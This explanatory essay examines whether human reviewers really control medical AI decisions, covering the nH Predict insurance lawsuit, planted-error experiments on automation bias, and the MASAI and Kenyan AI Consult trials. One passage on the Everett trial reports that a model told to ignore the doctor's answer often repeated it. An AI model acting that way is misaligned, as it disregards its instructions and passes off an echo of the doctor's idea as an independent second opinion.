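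One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had practically no room to disagree with the program. If it applied to an average, they could keep one patient longer, but only by sending another home sooner. In both cases, staff could recognize that an estimate was wrong and still have a strong reason to follow it.

UnitedHealth Group gives a very different account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that nH Predict helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve cover but not deny it. Only the roughly 122 medical directors, all physicians, may deny it, and the company says they review each case individually without relying on nH Predict.

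Even if all of that is true, the program may still influence denials. UnitedHealth says coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, although they choose the final date. A patient reviewed on day 14 can lose cover earlier than one reviewed on day 21, even if the physician never sees the algorithm's estimate. To know who controls the outcome, a court would have to look at how a case reached the physician as well as what the physician did.

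The 90% error rate that critics often attribute to nH Predict is, according to the complaint, the approximate share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with nothing known about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that private Medicare plans overall reversed more than 80% of appealed denials in 2023, so a high reversal rate isn't unique to this algorithm.

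The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. A judge dismissed most of the claims but let two contract claims continue, because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The lawsuit therefore depends on whether they did. In its *Order* of March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told the company to hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff. According to a 2024 Senate report cited in the order, UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, the company behind the program. Because naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived along with the algorithm, it is unclear from this figure which of them caused the increase.

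*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and sets an approximate trial-ready date of December 2027. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the plaintiffs were still opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence in August 2026.

### Medicare's own pilot

The US government began a related experiment in January 2026. Traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has rarely required approval before treatment. In the WISeR pilot ("Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction"), technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests in six states for certain services, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician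 to make any decision that Medicare shouldn't pay.

Applying the requirement only to refusals makes sense, since a wrongly approved treatment usually does the patient less harm than a wrongly refused one. But the requirement wouldn't have changed much at Cigna, where licensed doctors signed the denials. The companies in the pilot earn a share of the spending they avert, so they have a reason to want clinicians who refuse quickly. Whether the clinicians have control depends on how much time they get, what they see, and what happens to them if they often disagree with the software.

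### The doctor who agrees 99% of the time

A careful doctor should nearly always agree with a very good system, so a very high rate of agreement doesn't prove that nobody is checking, even though the Cigna case might suggest it does. Suppose two doctors each review 1,000 scans that a program has sorted into "clear" and "suspicious", and the program is wrong about 12 of them.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
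|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the program | 99% | 99% |
| Program's errors corrected | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Correct results overturned | 1 | 10 |
| Errors after review | 4 | 22 |

A hospital that monitored only how often doctors agreed with the AI couldn't tell a doctor who studied every scan from one who overruled the AI on ten scans picked at random to make her record look independent. Setting a minimum number of overrides would encourage doctors to overrule the AI at random.

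Doctor A also controlled the results of the 990 scans on which she agreed with the program, because she would have overruled it on any of them if the image had given her good reason to. This is the counterfactual part of the tracking condition, and it explains how someone can control a result without changing it.

A harder case is a doctor who has tested the program for a year and now accepts its "clear" results without looking at the scans. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe pilots who, in split-second emergencies, defer by default to a collision-avoidance system they can override. The doctor's policy may be just as reasonable, and she is responsible for adopting it. But although she controls the policy, she doesn't control the individual result, because nothing in a particular scan could change her mind. A patient who has heard that "a doctor checked your scan" would be right to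 feel misled.

### What to measure instead

The most direct measure is the share of planted errors that a person catches. A hospital can mix old scans with known results into a radiologist's list, attach wrong scores to some of them, and count how many she corrects. It must also count the correct scores she overturns, because someone who overrules everything will catch every planted error. The test needs enough cases to give a reasonably precise estimate. If she catches 15 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%, while 75 out of 100 would narrow the range to about 65% to 83%. The planted errors should also resemble the program's real ones, since obvious mistakes would make her look better than she is.

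Time per case is easier to record, but it can only show that control was absent. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a file may stay open for ten minutes because the doctor has stepped away. Averages can also mislead, since a reviewer who spends ten minutes on one file and one second on each of 99 others averages about seven seconds per file. An insurer should therefore report how many cases fall below the time a competent person needs to read them.

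Another test is whether the outcome would change if the person's view did. In a sample of cases, the doctor records her own judgement before she sees the program's. Where the two differ, the hospital tracks which judgement was followed and which was right. The doctor still has control if she changes her mind because the program showed her something she had missed, but not if she keeps her view and the hospital ignores it. For nH Predict, the useful figure would be how many patients stayed longer than the estimate when their coordinator thought they should.

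The last thing to measure is the penalty for overriding. It includes discipline and lost pay, but also small amounts of extra work. If a teacher can accept a suggested mark with a click but must fill in a four-minute form to change it, changing 15 of 30 marks takes him an extra hour. Sterz and colleagues point out that having to explain their decisions can make people more attentive, but having to report an override may deter them from overriding even when they should. A school could keep the benefit and remove the deterrent by asking for explanations of a random sample of marks, including those the teacher accepted.

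## Whether doctors catch the machine's errors

Researchers have given several hundred clinicians wrong advice, usually about written cases or old scans, to see how much of it they fail to catch. They look for automation bias, the over-reliance that the AI Act warns about, and algorithm aversion, which means giving a machine's correct advice too little weight. The radiologist shows automation bias if she clears a scan with a tumour because the program scored it 0.1, and algorithm aversion if she dismisses a correct 0.8 because she thinks programs exaggerate.

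The same doctor can easily accept some of the program's wrong answers and reject some of its right ones. Suppose she can't tell good advice from bad, and follows the program in 65% of the cases where they disagree. In those cases, she accepts 65% of its wrong answers and rejects 35% of its right ones. If she becomes more sceptical and follows it only 40% of the time, she accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects 60% of the right ones. Changing how much she trusts the program reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, she has to get better at telling which answers are wrong.

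### Experiments with planted errors

Even simple programs can mislead doctors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the best-known experiments with X-rays. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating beside it, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

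| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. The size of the drop may not carry over to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start are more realistic, because doctors come to trust a good program in the same way, over thousands of scans.

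In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied a different kind of error, in which a model is consistently wrong for the same bad reason. According to The Hospitalist, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Their accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and 11.3 points lower when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model.

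On these figures, the biased predictions would cancel the benefit of the standard ones if they affected about 28% of patients. A hospital should worry well before that point, because a biased model tends to make errors on the same kind of patient. If those patients are the very old, they could be harmed even as the hospital's average accuracy goes up because everyone else benefits.

In a newer study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations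 for three of the six cases.

Physicians offered accurate AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. The first group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. Physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

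The averages cover all six cases, so they understate how much worse the second group did on the three with planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the second group got the top diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. That is a large drop from 90.5%, but the physicians were still right more often than not.

Unlike Jabbour's study, the Pakistani trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate doctors whom the errors misled from doctors who would have failed the case anyway and only missed out on a useful hint. Doctors of the second kind add to the gap even though the bad advice did them no harm. The trial does show that a course in critical evaluation doesn't fully protect doctors from a chatbot's mistakes.

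### Good advice that doctors underuse

Doctors also lose accuracy when they ignore good advice, which may be one reason why GPT-4 barely improved doctors' scores in the trial by Goh and colleagues. In the most detailed study of the problem, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists worked with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, gave a probability for each abnormality. It had an AUC of 85% and outperformed 78% of the radiologists.

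Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Accuracy here means agreement with five senior chest radiologists, since most chest conditions have no definitive test. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and got worse when the AI was unsure. The predictions also improved the estimates of radiologists who had been uncertain and worsened those of radiologists who had rightly been confident that nothing was there.

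To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of information. Slightly simplified, their equation is

log-odds after advice = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds before advice).

Someone who gives full weight to both the AI's evidence and their own assessment has b = 1 and d = 1. The best-fitting values for the radiologists were b = 0.26 for the AI's evidence and d = 0.88 for their own assessment. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by nine. Her estimate would rise to 69% with full weight on both, but it rises to only about 34% with the estimated weights.

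However, giving the AI's advice too little weight can't explain why the advice made some readings worse. A radiologist who only underweights the advice adjusts her judgment in the right direction, by too little. She gains less than she could, but if the advice changes her decision, the new decision is the one a perfect reasoner with the same information would make. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also mistakenly treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

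The AI's prediction isn't independent of the radiologist's own reading, because both are based on the same X-ray. Say a faint shadow leads the AI to put the chance of an abnormality at 30%, in a clinic where only 10% of patients have one. The radiologist has already decided that the shadow is harmless. She takes the 30% as new evidence and raises her estimate, although it is based mostly on the shadow she has already considered. In the data, when the AI's prediction lay between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas the correct calculation would have lowered them.

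Agarwal and colleagues prefer the term "automation neglect" to "aversion", which is slightly misleading because only 16% of the participating radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate. The same person gives the AI too little weight in general and is misled by it in particular cases, without disliking or revering it.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's prediction with their own information correctly, a hospital should give most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction. Giving cases to the AI alone would break the rule that a person makes the final decision. But the calculation is specific to the AI and radiologists in the study. A perfect combination of the two would have had an AUC of 88%, so the radiologists had something to add. Clinical history, which the AI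 never saw, made them measurably more accurate.

### Who benefits from the help

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used data on 140 of the radiologists from the same research project to test whether a hospital could predict which radiologists AI would help and which it would harm. Years of experience didn't predict who would benefit, and neither did specialising in the chest or having used AI before. Weaker radiologists didn't reliably benefit more than stronger ones either.

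That last finding contradicts a common belief, and Yu and colleagues show how an analyst could wrongly confirm it. A radiologist who has bad luck on the unaided scans will look weak, and will probably do better on the same scans the next time, with or without AI. If an analyst uses those scans to measure both her skill and her improvement, AI will seem to help weak readers. When the researchers measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, the apparent link between low skill and improvement was no longer statistically significant.

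The further the AI's prediction was from the truth, the less it helped. This was true for all conditions combined and for half of them when analyzed separately.

This result may be compatible with Dratsch's experiment, in which experience clearly helped, because the two studies measure different things. Dratsch measured how radiologists did when the advice was wrong, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of advice that was often right. An experienced radiologist may resist bad advice better but also make less use of good advice, so her overall gain could be the same as a beginner's. Neither study tests this explanation. Either way, a hospital can't assume that its senior staff will be the ones who benefit, so it would have to test each radiologist with and without the program. In Agarwal's sample, 48% of radiologists improved on average.

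### Both failures in the same study

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA, and then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

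Physicians who had been wrong switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when CORA was right, and those who had been right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when CORA was wrong. So they passed up more than a third of CORA's useful corrections and gave in to more than a third of those errors. They switched far more often when CORA was right, so they weren't following it blindly. But the counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87% of the time, so the physicians' final answers were less accurate than CORA's.

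*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) also found both failures. With a model that reasoned without acting as an agent, it reports rates of 27.4% for trusting wrong outputs and 52.9% for distrusting right ones. The counts behind these percentages (67 and 37) suggest that 27.4% of the outputs physicians trusted were wrong and 52.9% of those they distrusted were right. In that case, physicians trusted about 67 of 100 wrong outputs but distrusted only about 37 of 215 right ones, so their main failure would be trusting too much, although the percentages alone seem to show the opposite. Such rates can be compared between studies only if they are percentages of the same thing.

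In a trial with lung pathologists, however, most of the errors occurred when the AI was right. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help, and the AI displayed a wrong prediction in only 120 of them. The pathologists' final diagnosis was right in about 4,804 cases and wrong in the other 460, so at least 340 of the errors must have occurred when the AI had displayed the right answer. With a program this accurate, hospitals may lose more when doctors reject good advice than when they accept bad advice. Pathologists also see a wrong prediction only about once in 44 readings, which gives them little practice in spotting one.

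There is less evidence from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot assisted some patients' visits to specialists. A classifier given the doctors' notes did little better than chance at identifying which patients had used the chatbot, so the doctors don't seem to have copied the AI's assessments wholesale. But the notes could also look alike because doctors ignored the chatbot, including when it was right, so this isn't evidence that they caught its mistakes.

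### Explanations and citations

A warning light attached to each answer is the only remedy that has reduced the damage from planted errors in a randomised trial. Explanations have a much weaker record, though American device law exempts some software because it provides them.

Jabbour and colleagues gave about half of their clinicians image explanations, which show what part of an X-ray influenced the model. The explanations didn't restore the clinicians' accuracy, even though they showed that a biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Perhaps the clinicians glanced at the highlighted area and took it as a sign that the model had found something there.

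Explanations don't add much to good predictions either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The last increase could easily be due to chance.

Citations should be more useful, because a doctor can check the answer against its source. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether CORA's sources supported its answer, separately from whether the answer was right. The table shows how often physicians ended with the right answer when they had disagreed with CORA and one of the two was right.

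| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

A source that seemed to support CORA's answer made physicians more likely to follow that answer, whether or not it was correct. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians thought a source supported its answer, compared with 65.8% of the others. Relying on the sources is therefore a good policy overall, but it fails badly on the few wrong answers that have convincing references.

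The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions, though, and nobody assigned the sources at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to read the source as supporting it. If so, they might have accepted the wrong answer even without the citation. To find out, researchers would have to show some physicians a wrong answer with a convincing source and others the same answer without one.

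### Confidence scores and warning lights

Confidence scores may not help doctors decide when to look harder, even though they show how certain a model's prediction is. In Agarwal's experiment, the AI already gave its predictions as probabilities, so radiologists could see which ones were uncertain, but those were the predictions that made their readings worse.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint by Qazi and colleagues, reports better results from a simpler signal. The researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The light's colour was based on the average rating from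 three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

This is the best evidence for any remedy so far, but the errors may have been unusually easy for the lights to catch. The researchers inserted them deliberately, so the three other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. With real errors, four models that learned from similar textbooks might all overlook a rare disease. The light would then be green on a wrong answer, and a doctor who has learned to trust green lights may check less than she would have without one. A fairer test would use mistakes that ChatGPT made by itself. The physicians also got the light and the benchmark figure together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed to the gain.

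A hospital could go further and hide uncertain predictions. This reduces the harm from automation bias overall but increases false negatives, according to the full title of *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). For a disease like cancer, where a missed case can do far more harm than an extra test, the increase in false negatives could outweigh the benefit.

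### What training has and hasn't done

The physicians in both of Qazi's trials had taken courses in AI, and planted errors still hurt their performance. But neither trial compared them with untrained physicians, so the courses may still have helped somewhat. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which announces a talk on four studies, describes benefits from AI training but warns that physicians remain vulnerable when language models err.

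Agarwal's radiologists also had training, and it was more specific. They learned how the AI worked and how accurate it was, looked at 50 example patients with its predictions, and had to pass a comprehension test. They still gave the predictions too little weight, and they double-counted the X-ray evidence behind them, even though they had been told in the instructions that the AI used only the X-ray.

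Training might work better if it taught doctors how reliable their own judgment is. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin in which radiologists with a more accurate sense of their own reliability gained more from AI. That is a correlation, and a hospital would first have to find a way to teach accurate self-assessment. Practice with feedback on the correct answers might also help, for the reasons Berger and colleagues gave, but it hasn't been tested directly either. Medical schools have started to try practical exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that combined a lecture for second-year students with a web application in which they used a chatbot.

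### Doctor first or AI first

Little evidence supports the common suggestion that doctors should commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that it can't anchor them. Chanda's physicians all answered first, and they still gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases. In one of Agarwal's three designs, radiologists read each patient without the AI before they read the same patient with it, and the researchers found no sign that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses.

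The Stanford-led trial by Everett and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, compared doctors who saw the AI's opinion first with doctors who answered first. Those who saw the AI's opinion first did at least as well. The final diagnosis and next steps were worth four points. Among doctors who answered first, the AI's opinion then raised this score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, by a single point in 11 of the 12.

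The doctors and the AI each anchored on the other's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time if the doctor had gone first and pasted in her answers, compared with 3% if the AI had gone first. The researchers had told the model to ignore the doctor's answer, but it didn't always do so. A doctor may therefore mistake a repetition of her own idea for a second opinion. Almost all the doctors in both groups (96% and 97%) said the AI's recommendations made them more confident.

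The obvious fix is for the software to withhold the doctor's answer from the model until the model has finished its own. That would test the doctor-first order more fairly than this trial could, but Everett and colleagues didn't try it.

The trial also included no planted errors. The AI scored highly on its own, so doctors who relied on it early were getting good advice in most cases. With a worse model, or on patients for whom a good model fails, seeing the AI's answer first could easily do more harm than good. The trial is therefore a reason to doubt that it is always better for doctors to judge the case first, but it can't show which order catches more of the AI's mistakes.

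### A method for supervising trainees

A different approach is for an experienced doctor to question the person who used the AI. In 2025 Raja-Elie Abdulnour, Brian Gin and Christy Boscardin proposed a method for this in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They call it DEFT-AI, which stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI use.

Suppose a trainee tells her supervisor that a breathless patient has pneumonia, and mentions that she asked a chatbot. The supervisor first asks how she reached the diagnosis, what she asked the chatbot, and what else she considered. He then asks for evidence that this patient has pneumonia and that the chatbot can be relied on for this sort of question. If she can't explain why the patient has no fever, he points out that gap and teaches her what she was missing, such as the signs of a clot in the lung. Finally, he recommends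 how she should use AI in future. He might tell her to write down her own list of diagnoses before she opens the chatbot, or to keep using it for drug doses but check each one.

The method is sound in principle. A trainee who has only copied the chatbot's answer will struggle to defend it, and the supervisor will find this out before the patient gets the wrong treatment. Defending an answer also gives her practice in reasoning, which matters if relying on AI erodes doctors' skills. But the method is a teaching proposal that has not been tested in a trial, and the experiments suggest where it could fail. The physicians in Chanda's study often thought a source supported a wrong answer, and a supervisor who asks for evidence could make the same mistake. The supervisor may also be using the same chatbot as the trainee.

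A trial could compare trainees whose supervisors use the method with trainees whose supervisors don't, and count how many planted errors each group later catches when working alone. Even if the method worked, it would help only doctors who have a supervisor, and radiologists who sign their own reports have no one asking how they reached their conclusions.

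## What happens to patients and to doctors' skills in routine care

To find out whether patients end up better off, researchers have to give doctors the software in ordinary work and follow the people they treat, because experiments with planted errors can't show it. Two large randomised trials took this approach, one in Swedish breast screening and one in Kenyan primary care. In both, a person made the final decision.

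### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The second reader catches some cancers that the first one misses, but double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, and radiologists are in short supply. The Swedish trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need two readers. Almost 106,000 women took part between April 2021 and December 2022. The trial randomly assigned each woman to standard double reading or a reading with AI.

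In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Only 7% scored 10, so more than nine in ten women had one reader instead of two. Readers could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but readers were instructed to study the image before turning the marks on.

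A radiologist, or two together if the case was difficult, decided whether to recall each woman for further tests or clear her, so MASAI followed the final-decision rule. But the program's score determined how much attention the radiologists gave each woman. If a tumour scored 6, the woman lost the second reader who might have noticed it, and the remaining reader knew that the program had rated her low-risk.

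Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the readers. Radiologists who expect hardly any cancers among the low scores and more among the high scores should raise fewer false alarms in the first group and miss fewer cancers in the second. The same influence misled radiologists in the experiments with planted errors, so the safety of this design depends on how accurate the scores are. They seem fairly accurate. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. As a precaution, the trial let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone.

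The program flagged 655 mammograms, or 1.2%, as extra high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues say this shows how important it is that radiologists make the final decision.

The trial's later results partly support the radiologists, who overrode the default for about 400 women. Recalling all of these women would have raised the number of recalls in the AI group from 1,110 to about 1,510. Only 82 women in the whole AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, so at least 318 of the 400 were not. Most of the overrides therefore spared a woman an alarming recall without missing a cancer that surfaced soon afterwards. Judging the overrides properly would also require knowing how many of the 82 cancers were among those 400 women, which the totals don't show.

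### More cancers found, and about as many missed

The main question was whether less reading would lead to more interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, so their number is a good test of a screening programme. The final results came out in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

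| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened, raised about as many false alarms and did 44% fewer readings. The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 11 fewer with AI, but Gommers and colleagues give a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Some of the publicity overstates this result. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its title, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast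 cancers* says the method reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

It is also unclear how many of the extra cancers mattered. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings, so most of the 76 would probably not have been noticed before the next screening. Some would have been found then, perhaps larger and harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them, which doctors call overdiagnosis, led only to needless treatment.

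There are good signs that many of the extra cancers were worth finding. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, meaning that they could spread, and the increase was mostly in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's three main reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Screening with AI had a higher sensitivity, catching 80.5% of the cancers that came to light by the end of the follow-up, compared with 73.8% without it. But an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success in these figures, so they can't show whether the extra cancers were worth finding.

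MASAI also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show that the radiologists improved on the program. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing this. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98), and AI with one radiologist found slightly more (1.04). If those figures hold elsewhere, the radiologist adds little to the number of cancers found, though she may still prevent many false alarms.

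Detection was also higher with AI in routine programmes. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark's national programme, and that a German study of about 463,000 women found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither country assigned women at random, so other differences could explain part of the increase. MASAI is a strong reason for hospitals like the Swedish ones to adopt this kind of triage. It is weaker evidence for other hospitals, because mostly very experienced radiologists at one unit in Malmö did all the reading, using a single program.

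### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

A primary care clinic has to deal with almost any health problem, unlike a mammogram program, which looks for one disease. Clinical officers, who train for three years and see patients on their own, provide much of Kenya's primary care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested an adviser called AI Consult with 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network.

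AI Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the clinics' record system. It checked the notes as the officer typed them and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a critical concern. Officers got this advice without asking for it and could ignore it. The researchers randomly assigned officers to work with or without AI Consult for about three months in 2025, because an officer who alternated might have used what she learned from it when treating patients without it. They phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians judged whether the treatment had failed, for instance because the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had a diagnosis that the officer had missed.

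The officers with AI Consult kept better records. The physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and these officers had 74% higher odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis and 71% higher odds for the treatment plan. This is good evidence of better decisions, but the system let officers copy the adviser's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the wording rather than the care.

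Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it, but the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic saw 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without it, while another saw 90 and 585. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. This is consistent with a modest benefit, but it isn't strong evidence for one, because the results favor AI Consult only after the adjustment.

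The trial also recorded how officers used the advice, which vignette studies can only simulate. The physicians examined 1,000 cases in which the adviser had shown a red alert. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the officer's response was justified in 284 cases. Some officers may have had reasons that the record didn't show, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. Even so, good advice went unused far more often than bad advice did harm, and some patients may have received worse care because officers were free to decide.

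An earlier study in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, July 2025), had raised expectations. It reported that clinicians with access to AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* describes the study as the work of OpenAI and Penda Health and says it covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. All the clinicians who had used AI Consult and answered a survey said it improved their care.

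Both studies found that decisions improved, so they agree more than their headlines suggest. Only the trial was designed to test whether fewer patients then had a treatment failure, and it did not show that they did. The way the tool was introduced may have mattered. Korom and colleagues say their results required an active effort to encourage clinicians to use it, whereas the trial added no incentives and left officers to use it as they liked. The trial may therefore be a better guide to what happens when a clinic simply switches the software on.

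### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

Most patients in the trial recovered whatever the officer did. Treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients without AI Consult, so there were few failures to prevent. Better advice also doesn't always make a patient healthier. Suppose AI Consult could correct the treatment of 60 patients in every 1,000. If officers act on two thirds of the corrections, 40 patients get a better plan. If three quarters of those patients follow it, 30 benefit from the change, and if one in ten of them would otherwise have got worse, AI Consult prevents three failures. The failure rate then falls from 20 per 1,000 to 17. The trial was large enough to detect a fall to 10, a drop more than three times as large.

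These percentages are invented, but the trial found gaps of this kind. Only about 5% of the patients whom officers classified as at risk of diabetes were tested for it, with or without AI Consult. Fewer than a quarter of the patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. AI advice that improves diagnosis can do little for patients who don't get the tests or drugs they need.

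Two weeks may also be too short to show some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would otherwise have sent the child home. If she had, the child might well have seemed healthy in a phone call 14 days later, and the trial would have recorded the same result as if she had caught the defect. The same is true of high blood pressure, which usually takes years to cause harm.

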